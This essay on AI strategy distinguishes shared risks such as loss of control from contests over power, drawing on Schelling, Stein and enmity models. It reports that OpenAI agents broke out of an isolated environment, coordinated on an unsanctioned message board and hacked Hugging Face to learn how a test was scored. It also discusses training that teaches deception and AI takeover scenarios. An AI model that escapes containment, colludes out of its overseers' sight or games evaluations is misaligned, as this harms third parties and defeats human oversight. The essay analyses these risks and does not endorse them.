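# Shared AI Risks and Contests for Power: Telling Them Apart in Strategy

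## The two problems and the actors who face them

Writers on AI strategy deal with two kinds of problem. A shared-interest risk is an outcome that every actor in question considers worse than what they could achieve by preventing it. The standard example is humans losing control of AI systems, which would harm every powerful actor at once. A distributive conflict is a dispute over who gets the power or benefits that AI brings, where one side's gain is another's loss. The two are usually mixed, and people who disagree about what to do often have different kinds in mind.

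Anthropic and OpenAI, two rival American AI companies, ran into both problems in 2026. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person guiding each step) broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that OpenAI had "effectively lost control of its technology". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He warned that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This is one executive's forecast, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam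 Altman, quickly agreed that the industry should slow down, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

Neither company wanted to slow down alone. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Martin's description is a bit more hopeful than that label, because if each company would slow down once it had some assurance about the other, they are in a trust dilemma, where each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint in return.

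### What could go wrong, and for whom

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of everyone who should be directing them, and nobody can correct or stop them. The Hugging Face hack fell short of this because it ended and did little damage. Holden Karnofsky describes one route to full loss of control in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Developers train AI by trial and error, rewarding the answers they think are right. When they are confused or misinformed, they reward wrong answers and so unintentionally train the AI to deceive. If the resulting system has aims its developers never intended and is powerful enough to defeat humans, it is a disaster for everyone.

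Such a system lacks intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whoever the operator is. An intent-aligned system would therefore work for a would-be dictator as readily as for a hospital.

Power concentration occurs when a small group gains control that others can no longer check. Karnofsky argues that AI might cause this if it can squeeze hundreds of years of scientific and technological progress into a few months. A country that built such AI a few months before its rivals would then have, in effect, technology hundreds of years ahead of theirs. Karnofsky roughly compares this to European colonial expansion, in which a handful of fairly small countries came to rule large parts of the globe. AI could concentrate power in this way even if it did exactly what its operators asked.

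Fear of this kind goes back to OpenAI's beginnings, and it focused on particular people. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). A year later Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two more of OpenAI's founders, then applied the same argument to Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman* quotes a message in which they shared the worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AI to create a dictatorship, and objected for the same reason to a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator. The contest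 over power therefore takes place within companies as well as between them, so it makes sense to count their leaders as separate actors.

Employees have also acted separately. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories say that companies and countries alike are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) relayed an Axios story that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most capable internal models.

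Governments can restrain companies, but they also race each other, and Amodei's proposals depend on them in both roles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first and wants the United States to maintain its export controls. He also calls for coordination with China on AI safety and praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

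The public would suffer from a loss of control along with everyone else, and could lose from power concentration whichever company wins. Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how people use AI. But the three steps of the plan are outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, so the public takes part only through whoever represents it. Karpf (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the AI industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya was harsher, saying in a post that Berkowitz quotes that Amodei was making a case for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. These critics could be right about who would gain from the remedy even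 if Amodei is right about the danger.

### Conflict and common interest in one situation

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory of such cases during the Cold War. In a zero-sum situation, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the two have nothing to agree about. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated this as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and "otherwise not even in war". Two countries at war usually prefer a limited war to one that destroys them both. For the same reason, winning in Schelling's sense means doing well by one's own values rather than doing better than the adversary.

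The sale of a house involves both elements. In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. If the owner would accept anything above $15,000, every price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, so they share an interest in making a deal. But within that range, each dollar off the price is a gain for the buyer and an equal loss for the owner, so their interests in the price are opposed. Schelling called the search for mutual gains the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining and the contest over their division the "distributional" aspect.

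Fighting over the terms can prevent a deal that both sides want. In Schelling's example, a buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 for a house or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, so the owner must accept $16,000 or get nothing. This works unless the owner has meanwhile made an equally binding promise to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale and neither gets the deal they wanted.

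Schelling's name for this is a mixed-motive game, one in which the parties have some interests in common and others opposed. A simple way to recognise one is to compare the possible outcomes two at a time. If the sides disagree about which is better in every pair, the conflict is pure. If they agree about every pair, all they have to do is coordinate. Anything in between is mixed. Take three outcomes for Anthropic and OpenAI: Anthropic builds very powerful AI first and keeps control of it, OpenAI does so, or nobody keeps control. The companies disagree about the first two. Provided each would rather see its rival succeed than see AI escape everyone, they agree that either is better than the third. (Whether real rivals meet that condition is a question of its own, and the answer may differ between companies and states.)

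In the 1980 preface, Schelling recalled how the book had changed the thinking of John Strachey, a British politician and former defence minister. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but had assumed they could be separated. After reading the book, he saw them as aspects of a single structure. With AI, engineers can't handle the loss of control while diplomats separately handle the struggle for power, because the important decisions affect both. When a company decides how soon to train its next model, it affects both how much time it has to make that model safe and how far ahead of its competitors it will be.

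Schelling's theory has limits as a guide to AI. It assumes that the parties calculate their advantage consistently, and Schelling warned that its results might be a caricature of real behaviour. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling also remarked that the book is mostly about relationships between two parties. AI involves at least four leading American companies, several governments, and a public that has no part in the bargaining.

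### Caution, competition and a blind spot

In 2021, Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* described two ways of thinking about AI strategy, the "caution" frame and the "competition" frame, and many people still use those names. People who think in terms of caution worry about how and when the world develops AI that can automate scientific progress, and above all about developing it too fast. People who think in terms of competition worry about which governments and companies develop it first, and whether those in charge will be wise or authoritarian.

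The caution frame covers some contests for power as well as shared risks. Karnofsky ranks the possible transitions to a world with advanced AI, and a takeover by misaligned AI is the worst. The next worst is a contest for power that has escalated out of control, in which rival coalitions that already have advanced AI expand as fast as they can or go to war, perhaps ending with one regime in permanent control. Karnofsky prefers a negotiated settlement between countries, and ranks highest a world coordinated enough to postpone every irreversible step while people work out what they want.

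The two frames lead to contradictory actions. Someone worried about haste will want to discourage investors and governments from investing heavily in AI research, and to build trust between the major powers, while someone worried about who wins will want to speed up the companies and countries they trust, and will often favour a more adversarial foreign policy. If a donor funds a new AI company run by unusually careful people, someone worried about who wins will see good people moving closer to the lead, while someone worried about haste will see another competitor in a race that was already too fast. Karnofsky cited starting a new AI lab as an action whose effect on the chance of a good outcome is often very hard to judge.

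Some of the disagreement is about how hard it is to align AI. If it is very hard, avoiding misaligned AI matters far more than anything else. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it effectively, so the main question is who builds it first. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest were spread across the range between. The survey is old and was never a careful sample, but it shows how people who agreed that AI was important could want opposite things done about it.

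Karnofsky feared that people would overrate the competition frame. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than helping everyone avoid a disaster caused by sloppy design, and people are overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company is also exciting and often lucrative, while misaligned AI is abstract and sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to distrust one's enthusiasm for the competition frame, but they do not show that it is wrong. Karnofsky put serious weight on both frames and was unsure which mattered more. People can also hold both at once. For example, a cautious person might want one country to hurry now to build a lead that it can later use to work on safety. Amodei makes a related case that coordinated pacing would allow more time for alignment work without giving up the American lead.

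Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had nearly the opposite worry in the same year, that people in the field were thinking too little about power. By Critch's account, influential thinkers had deliberately avoided asking whose values AI would serve because they feared provoking companies and governments into fighting over it, and Critch had sometimes done the same. Researchers had also grown irritated with the question. When they tried to explain that AI might threaten human existence, listeners would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be, and the conversation would drift off topic, so they learned to resist the question. Their technical work also started from the simplest case, one AI system serving one person, and many of them disliked politics. Critch argued that by 2021 avoiding the question no longer served any purpose, since governments and companies had already noticed that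 AI mattered and were competing over it.

Critch presented much of this as personal experience and speculation. Still, some of the alignment researchers who replied did not really deny the pattern. They said they had chosen to work on preventing outcomes in which nobody gets what they want, and feared that arguments about who should hold power would displace that work. *What just happened?*, a later essay on the same community, is more critical. It says the community failed to notice who was arguing in bad faith because of an extreme fear of publicly criticising powerful people.

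Karnofsky and Critch were correcting opposite errors, and a company or government that takes both seriously still has to decide whether it can cooperate with rivals to keep control of AI while competing with them over nearly everything else. It also has to decide what to tell those rivals, since a technique that makes AI safer may also make a competitor's systems more capable. And it has to judge which interventions work, given that one that allows more time for safety may also determine who ends up in charge.

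## How to tell a shared risk from a distributive conflict

Whether rivals can cooperate over AI depends partly on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose countries A and B are both trying to build very powerful AI. A might succeed and keep its systems safe, or B might. They might share control of a safe system. Or a disaster, such as humans losing control of AI, might leave neither with what it wanted. Each country ranks these four outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

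| Outcome | A's ranking | B's ranking | B's ranking if it dreads A's success more than disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds safely | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B succeeds safely | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B share control | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disaster | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the first two columns of rankings, both countries put the disaster below every outcome they could reach by preventing it, so it is a shared risk. Comparing how they rank the remaining outcomes reveals the distributive conflict. A prefers its own success, then sharing, then B's success. B's order is the reverse, so any change among these outcomes that pleases one country displeases the other. Real rankings may conflict less. If both countries put shared control first, they disagree only about who should win if sharing fails.

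In the last column, B prefers a disaster to A's success. If preventing the disaster means that A wins, B has no reason to help. The risk is then not shared, however much A fears it.

The result depends on what an actor must give up to prevent the disaster. A country that could avoid disaster only by giving up its AI industry has to compare the disaster with being safe and having no AI industry. The result also depends on which actors are on the list. The political scientist Arthur Stein noted in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) that more than two actors cannot all be in zero-sum conflict with one another. If every loss for A is a gain for both B and C, then B and C gain together.

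### The enmity scale

Rankings show where interests clash, but not how badly. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first AI, in which each outcome has a numerical value. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival.

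At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as nobody causes a disaster, so there is nothing to fight over. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and a team that is sure to lose gains nothing from the winner being careful. Most cases presumably lie in between. If e is 0.3, a team loses 0.3 when its rival wins safely, and another 0.7 if the rival's project ends in disaster. The two teams are fighting over the 0.3, but both want to protect the 0.7. If e is 1.5, a rival's success is worth −0.5, which is worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention such teams but leave them outside the scope of their paper.

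"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because e is a ratio. It is how much worse a country considers its rival's success than its own, divided by how much worse it considers disaster than its own success. A country's enmity therefore falls if it comes to trust its rival, but also if it decides that a disaster would be worse than it had thought.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate number for each half of the ratio. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1 and covers hostility, how far the benefits of superintelligence spill over to the loser, and how quickly winning turns into military power. C is the loss from uncontrolled AI, measured against a safe win worth 1. C can exceed 1 because human extinction might be a far bigger loss than victory would be a gain.

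If losing safely is worth 1 − W and disaster is worth −C, the two numbers can be combined into a single measure of enmity, e = W / (1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a disaster is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), enmity is 0.5. If C rises to 9, enmity falls to 0.1, although the loser of the race still gets nothing. So the older single-number scale can describe someone who fears disaster much more than defeat. Keeping two numbers is useful in practice because persuading a government that AI is dangerous is a different job from persuading it that its rival is harmless. Neither version covers actors who prefer disaster to losing, since W / (1 + C) cannot exceed 1.

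Such actors may still want to prevent a disaster while they have a chance of winning. If A expects to win a safe race with probability p, the race is worth p + (1 − p)(1 − e) to A, or 1 − (1 − p)e. This is better than certain disaster as long as e is below 1/(1 − p). With an even chance of winning, A has a reason to prevent disaster at any enmity below 2. That limit falls to 1.25 if A's chance drops to one in five, and to 1 if A has no chance of winning. A bitter enemy might therefore cooperate on safety while the race is close and lose interest as it falls behind.

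Shared control has no fixed place on the scale, but a risk of disaster can make it more attractive than racing. Suppose two evenly matched countries each have an enmity of 0.8. A race with no risk of disaster is worth 0.6 to each, halfway between 1 for winning and 0.2 for losing. If each values shared control at 0.55, they will race. But if one race in five ends in disaster, racing is worth only 0.48, and both would rather share, provided that sharing is safe. The shared risk has changed what each country will accept in the contest for power, even though their enmity is the same.

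These numbers are only illustrations. A government may not have a single value of e, because its generals, finance ministry and AI companies might each fill in the table differently.

### Common interests and common aversions

Each country chooses its own actions, not the final result, so knowing how countries rank the outcomes isn't enough to predict what they will do. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) distinguishes two ways separate choices can go wrong.

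In a dilemma of common interests, actors who choose separately end up with a result that all of them like less than another they could have had. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Stein's historical example is trade in the 1930s. Any one country could gain by taxing imports while the others kept their markets open, but when they all taxed imports, trade collapsed and everyone was poorer. Stein calls the way out collaboration. Countries must agree exactly what counts as cheating and be able to detect it quickly, because each is still tempted to cheat.

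In a dilemma of common aversions, the actors want to avoid the same outcome but disagree about what should happen instead. For example, when two cars reach a crossing together, neither driver wants to crash or to wait. They only need to coordinate on a rule about who goes first. The rule needs little policing, because a driver who ignores it risks being in the crash.

The choice of rule still matters. Giving way to the car on the right prevents crashes, but so would a rule that Cadillacs always go before Volkswagens. Stein calls the second rule "coordination for the powerful" because the same drivers get their way every time. An AI agreement could have the same flaw if it prevented disaster but always favored the strongest country.

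Both countries rank loss of control last in the first two columns of the table, which suggests a common aversion, but Stein's account of the tragedy of the commons shows why that ranking can mislead. Herders share a pasture that too many animals will ruin. Each herder would most like to graze freely while the others hold back. Next best is for everyone to hold back, and then for everyone to graze freely, even if that ruins the pasture. The worst outcome is to hold back alone. A country could reason about AI the same way. If its rival is going to race regardless, holding back leaves it with much of the danger and little chance of winning. It could rank disaster last among the four outcomes and still race. The problem would then be one of common interests, and any agreement would need policing.

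Stein also describes actors who stop sharing an aversion. Countries used to claim radio frequencies roughly first come, first served, and everyone wanted to keep stations from jamming each other. As more countries became independent, the band filled up, and some newcomers could not get on the air. They preferred a jammed frequency to none, hoping that the other broadcaster would eventually give up. Their unwillingness to accept an orderly system that left them out put them above 1 on the enmity scale, though they need not have hated anyone.

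### Creating and claiming value

Negotiation researchers draw a similar distinction between ways of negotiating. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie set it out in a 1965 book on bargaining between employers and unions, which Fells (1998) revisits in *Overcoming the Dilemmas in Walton and McKersie's Mixed Bargaining Strategy*. Distributive bargaining is the kind of contest over shares that Schelling described. In integrative bargaining, the parties are open with each other and look for a solution that suits both. Walton and McKersie thought most labour negotiations called for a mixture of the two.

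When negotiators' interests are partly shared and partly opposed, the tactics for enlarging the joint gain interfere with the tactics for claiming a share of it. In principle, negotiators should work together to make the gain as large as possible and then fight over the shares. But people who know that a fight is coming are reluctant to be open beforehand, and someone who seems cooperative may only be looking for an advantage.

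Fells followed one such negotiation at the City of Rockingham, a local authority near Perth in Australia with just over 200 employees. Management wanted the work done more efficiently and the unions wanted better pay. They agreed to review the work jointly, knowing they would then have to bargain over the results. Working more efficiently could pay for higher wages, but the two sides would still have to decide how much of the saving should go to the staff.

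David Lax and James Sebenius later described the same two activities as creating value and claiming it, and called the tension between them the negotiator's dilemma. *Business Lawyers and Value Creation for Clients* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1995) illustrates it with a trade in fruit. Someone with oranges who prefers apples can make a good swap with someone who has apples and prefers oranges, but only if they learn each other's tastes. Once the orange owner admits to wanting apples, the apple owner can exploit that openness by pretending not to care for oranges and demanding more of them.

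Preventing an AI disaster creates the kind of value that Gilson and Mnookin compare to clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Deciding who leads in AI, who accepts inspectors and who pays for the precautions means claiming value. Two governments can sincerely agree that they want to avoid a disaster and still have nearly everything left to negotiate. Sebenius complained in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* that scholars who simply divide behavior into cooperating and defecting overlook both how states divide the gains and how much more they could have gained together.

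### Six hard cases

**AI-assisted bioterrorism.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could help governments or terrorists invent new biological weapons. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, so rival governments and AI companies share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists. The terrorists want the disaster, so they are not among those who share the risk. A government that wants its own biological weapons is a different case, because it is in an arms contest with its neighbours.

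Governments that agree about the threat from terrorists can still disagree about the remedy, because it would burden some companies and countries more than others. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can add filters, but one that lets anyone download its model can't take it back and may have to stop publishing models. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises, participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits broadly and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. A state that stayed out would get some protection from a pandemic but lose access to chips.

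**Accidental war.** By definition, neither side wants an accidental war. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could make one more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that it might tempt governments to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AI would let one country destroy another's nuclear forces, because even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of such a strike could be enough to make states quick to fire. They have the better argument about accidental war, since a false belief is enough to cause one.

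The obvious remedy is a rule that a human must make every launch decision, but it burdens some countries more than others. A country with well-hidden submarines gives up little by accepting the rule, while one that fears losing all its missiles before its leaders can react gives up a possible deterrent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to these weaker states. The stronger country could compensate by limiting the weapons that its rival fears, but it would then bear part of the burden of prevention itself.

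**Theft of model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. When one government steals them from another country's company, the conflict is mostly distributive, because the thief catches up and the owner loses its lead. If a terrorist group steals them, both governments lose, so the risk is shared. Theft between governments can also increase a shared risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a scenario in which a leak of weights to a foreign power sets off a race to copy and scale up the system, with contingency plans for strikes on data centres and chip factories.

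The owner normally pays for security and works more slowly because of it. Its rivals benefit when that security keeps terrorists out, but they are unlikely to contribute to defences that also keep out their own spies.

**Gradual loss of human influence.** *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI system did what its user intended. Competition pushes people to rely on AI for more and more decisions, until society no longer responds to human feedback. For most of this process there is no loss of control, because the systems still obey and people could in theory take the decisions back.

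Hardly anyone would choose this outcome, but the steps toward it are profitable. A bank that keeps human loan officers while its competitors automate has higher wage costs immediately, but the benefit of its restraint is spread across society. This is the herders' problem again, and whoever holds back first loses the most. The owners of the AI may also do well for years, and so prefer letting the process get fairly far along to preventing it. They might share the risk only once the process is hard to reverse.

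Some dangers fall mostly on weaker countries. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks would cost a poor country $50 billion and a rich one $2 billion, and only the rich country can prevent them, at a cost of $5 billion. Both countries dislike the attacks, but if the rich country has to pay for all of the prevention, it would rather lose $2 billion than spend $5 billion, so the attacks are not a shared risk under the ranking test.

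They become one if the poor country contributes more than $3 billion. Any payment between $3 billion and $50 billion would leave both better off, and within that range they are haggling over a price, like Schelling's buyer and homeowner. If the poor country can't find the money, it might offer something the rich country values more than it does, such as access to a port, or refuse to cooperate on something the rich country cares about, much as the excluded broadcasters preferred jamming the radio to being left off it. Calling such a danger shared because everyone would like it to go away hides the fact that the main victim would be paying for protection.

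**A risk that rulers share and their people do not.** Two autocrats may both fear AI tools that help citizens to organise protests. With only the autocrats on the list, this is a shared risk, and they have good reason to cooperate in suppressing the tools. Add their citizens, and many of them will rank the rulers' disaster near the top. Stein made the general point in another footnote: a prisoner's dilemma is a dilemma only for the prisoners, and the rest of society may be quite happy with how it turns out. Companies that compete would often prefer to collude, while the public would rather they didn't. (A small group that used AI to seize power would create the opposite case, a danger to the ruled that their rulers need not share.)

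Under the autocrats' agreement, the citizens would lose useful tools and some of their freedom, whether or not they became any safer. An agreement to restrict AI could contain some terms that reduce a shared risk and others that favor the autocrats over their citizens. Most citizens would probably welcome a ban on systems that help people design viruses, but they would have less reason to welcome a ban on systems that translate foreign news.

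## Do rivals really share an interest in preventing loss of control?

Even bitter rivals, a common argument goes, should help each other keep AI under human control, because nobody wins if it escapes. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Losing control of AI would be bad for every powerful actor.
2. Each of them would find it worse than a rival's victory.
3. They believe this.
4. Each can act on that belief without a rival exploiting it.

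If one of these fails for some company or government, it may have no selfish reason to hold back, however real the danger is.

### Would everyone lose?

The boldest advocates of the argument think that the people racing to build AI have misjudged their own interests and should be persuaded rather than defeated. If AI kills everyone, the head of the winning company dies too. If AI turns out well, everyone will be so well off that having run the winning company will be worth very little.

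Katja Grace, who studies AI risk and surveys AI researchers about it, makes a more careful case in *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Grace compares advocates of faster AI development who win control over its pace to a dog that gets away from its owner and runs into the road. The dog has won the struggle, but whether it is better off depends on the traffic. In most contests for power, Grace adds, the winner gains at the loser's expense. With AI, Grace argues, most people want to live and have a great future, so they are on the same side and disagree mainly about the facts.

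Some people who replied to Grace wanted a different future. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development, wrote that AIs able to plan far ahead would have moral value even if their preferences looked meaningless to humans. He wants people alive today to keep living and thriving, but does not particularly favour humans over AIs in the distant future. Another commenter said that many enthusiasts regard AI as a continuation of humanity, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children".

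Someone who builds an AI in order to hand the world over to it has not lost control of it, because the AI is doing what its maker wanted, at everyone else's expense. This is a distributive conflict between the maker and the rest of humanity, so others can't count on the maker to help prevent the handover. Probably few people in charge of governments and AI companies want such a handover.

Probably a larger group would hate to see AI escape but would accept some chance of it. Adam Kaufman, who also replied to Grace, observed that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that serves humanity. Others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even for a 90% chance of utopia.

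People willing to gamble on faster AI development aren't necessarily greedy. Barnett asked how bad it would be if slowing AI down delayed medicines that could have saved people's ageing parents. Logan Riggs made a rough estimate of the harm from such a delay. About 1% of people die each year, so if AI could put a stop to death, each year of waiting would mean losing about 1% of everyone alive. By that estimate, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Michael Dickens pointed out that this leaves out everyone who is not yet born, and that counting them would justify a long delay for a much smaller cut in risk. People who agree about how likely a catastrophe is can therefore still disagree about whether to wait a year.

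This does little to weaken the claim that loss of control would be bad for nearly every powerful actor, but it shows how little follows from that claim. A person can consider disaster the worst outcome and still accept a large risk of it if the prize is big enough or the alternative bad enough.

### Would it be worse than losing to a rival?

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that it hardly matters who wins. If AI packs thousands of years of progress into a few, whoever controls it will have so much to give away that dividing it up will no longer be a serious problem. Xi Jinping, China's leader, put Uighurs in camps because he feared they would revolt, but nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled such AI, so that ruler would not need camps. The ruler would only have to be decent enough not to ruin things for everyone else, and the essay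 judges that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all pass that test. Someone who agrees with this argument has an enmity close to 0.

This is too optimistic about rulers. They oppress people partly out of fear, but some also persecute people for their religion or because they enjoy being obeyed. A ruler who no longer needs workers, soldiers or taxpayers has less to fear from the public, but also less reason to please it. Intent alignment would not restrain a fanatic, and a society that one group considers ideal can be terrible for another.

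At the other extreme, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology poses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* quotes both as examples of the case for racing. Taken literally, both statements imply an enmity of 1 or more.

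A government with enmity this high can rationally build something that it knows might destroy it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds off, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which would end in either loss of control or decisive Chinese military superiority. In this scenario, the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because it prefers a 10% chance of ruin to a 20% chance.

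Lower enmity reverses the decision. Suppose China would run the same 10% risk of losing control, and the United States would be content if neither country built a superintelligence. The United States' expected loss on the enmity scale is 0.1 if it builds and 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9e) if it holds off, so holding off is better whenever e is below about 0.44. The decision changes only because of how much worse extinction seems than defeat, since the estimates of danger are the same as before.

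The physicist Arthur Compton's enmity was very low by this measure. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test, which some feared might burn up the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and do not ask governments to adopt it. They also reject the political scientist Nathan Sears's argument that states that want to survive should put threats to humanity first, since no state would survive human extinction. A state might accept that premise and still judge that guarding against extinction exposes it to a more likely threat, such as conquest.

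How bad defeat would be also depends on what the winner could do. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that the first country to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task) could then dominate everyone else, which is the prospect that makes racing look urgent. A winner might need AI many generations ahead of its rivals', because rivals only one step behind could still use their AI to defend themselves. They could also steal the winner's model, train their own on its answers, or sabotage its data centres. If such countermeasures work, a country can recover from coming second, and its enmity should fall.

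The premise probably holds best between companies. If OpenAI beats Anthropic to a safe superintelligence, Anthropic's owners lose a fortune, but they are alive and may still have the protection of the law. OpenAI's founders would have been less confident of this, since they worried in their emails about a rival becoming dictator. The premise is weaker between the United States and China, because the loser could forfeit its independence. Even then, a leader would find defeat as bad as extinction only if they hated the other side a great deal or expected life after defeat to be terrible.

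### Do the people in charge believe it?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents provided a concrete example of the danger when they attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

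The case for worrying about loss of control doesn't require AI to seek power for its own sake, only to pursue some aim that its makers did not intend. Here, hundreds of agents attacked another company together just to get a better mark. A sceptic could find it reassuring that they showed no sign of trying to rule the world, and the break-in is poor evidence about whether AI could defeat humanity. It still gives good reason not to assume that agents will stay where their makers put them.

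Several executives responded. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as reasons for slowing down. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Elon Musk joined calls for more government oversight. All three had talked about the dangers of AI for years, so the attack may have changed what they would say in public more than what they believed.

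Amodei's call to slow down did not persuade President Trump. The day after it, Trump told reporters that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports his comment that "whoever wins AI wins", and the argument that winning would itself help with the risks. The next day, Trump posted that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

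By November Trump sounded less dismissive. Asked in an interview whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the dangers were manageable. He added, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) describes this as some openness to safeguards, though how much remains unclear.

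Trump never suggested that losing control of AI would be acceptable. In September he said that it would not happen, and in November he said that America could manage the risk without falling far behind. The November position is easier to answer because it allows for safeguards that also bind China. But these are a politician's public remarks, and a change in tone over two months is weak evidence that his beliefs changed.

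Chinese leaders' beliefs are harder to read. Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But in November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, could threaten human survival. The essay isn't policy, but the party's theory journal would be unlikely to publish a worry that its leaders consider ridiculous. If Trump thinks that China is unconcerned, the two governments could be closer in their beliefs than either realises.

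People's beliefs about the danger also tend to suit their interests. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown, and a slower AI industry would buy fewer Nvidia chips. Anyone who profits from racing has a reason not to look too closely at the case against it, so it can be hard to tell whether they honestly disagree with that case or have avoided examining it. Explaining the danger to them may therefore not be enough.

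The executives who want to slow down do better on the same test. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as mockery, but calling for such regulation is fairly good evidence that they are sincere, since people rarely volunteer to lose money over a danger they have made up. The evidence is weaker if critics are right that Amodei's proposals would entrench the leading companies.

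Warnings about AI can also backfire. A government told that AI could invent new weapons and overthrow states within days has a reason to get it first. The warning lowers enmity by making disaster seem worse, but it also raises enmity by making the winner's advantage seem larger. A government that believes AI could be this powerful, but doubts that people could lose control of it, will race harder than before.

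### What happens to whoever holds back?

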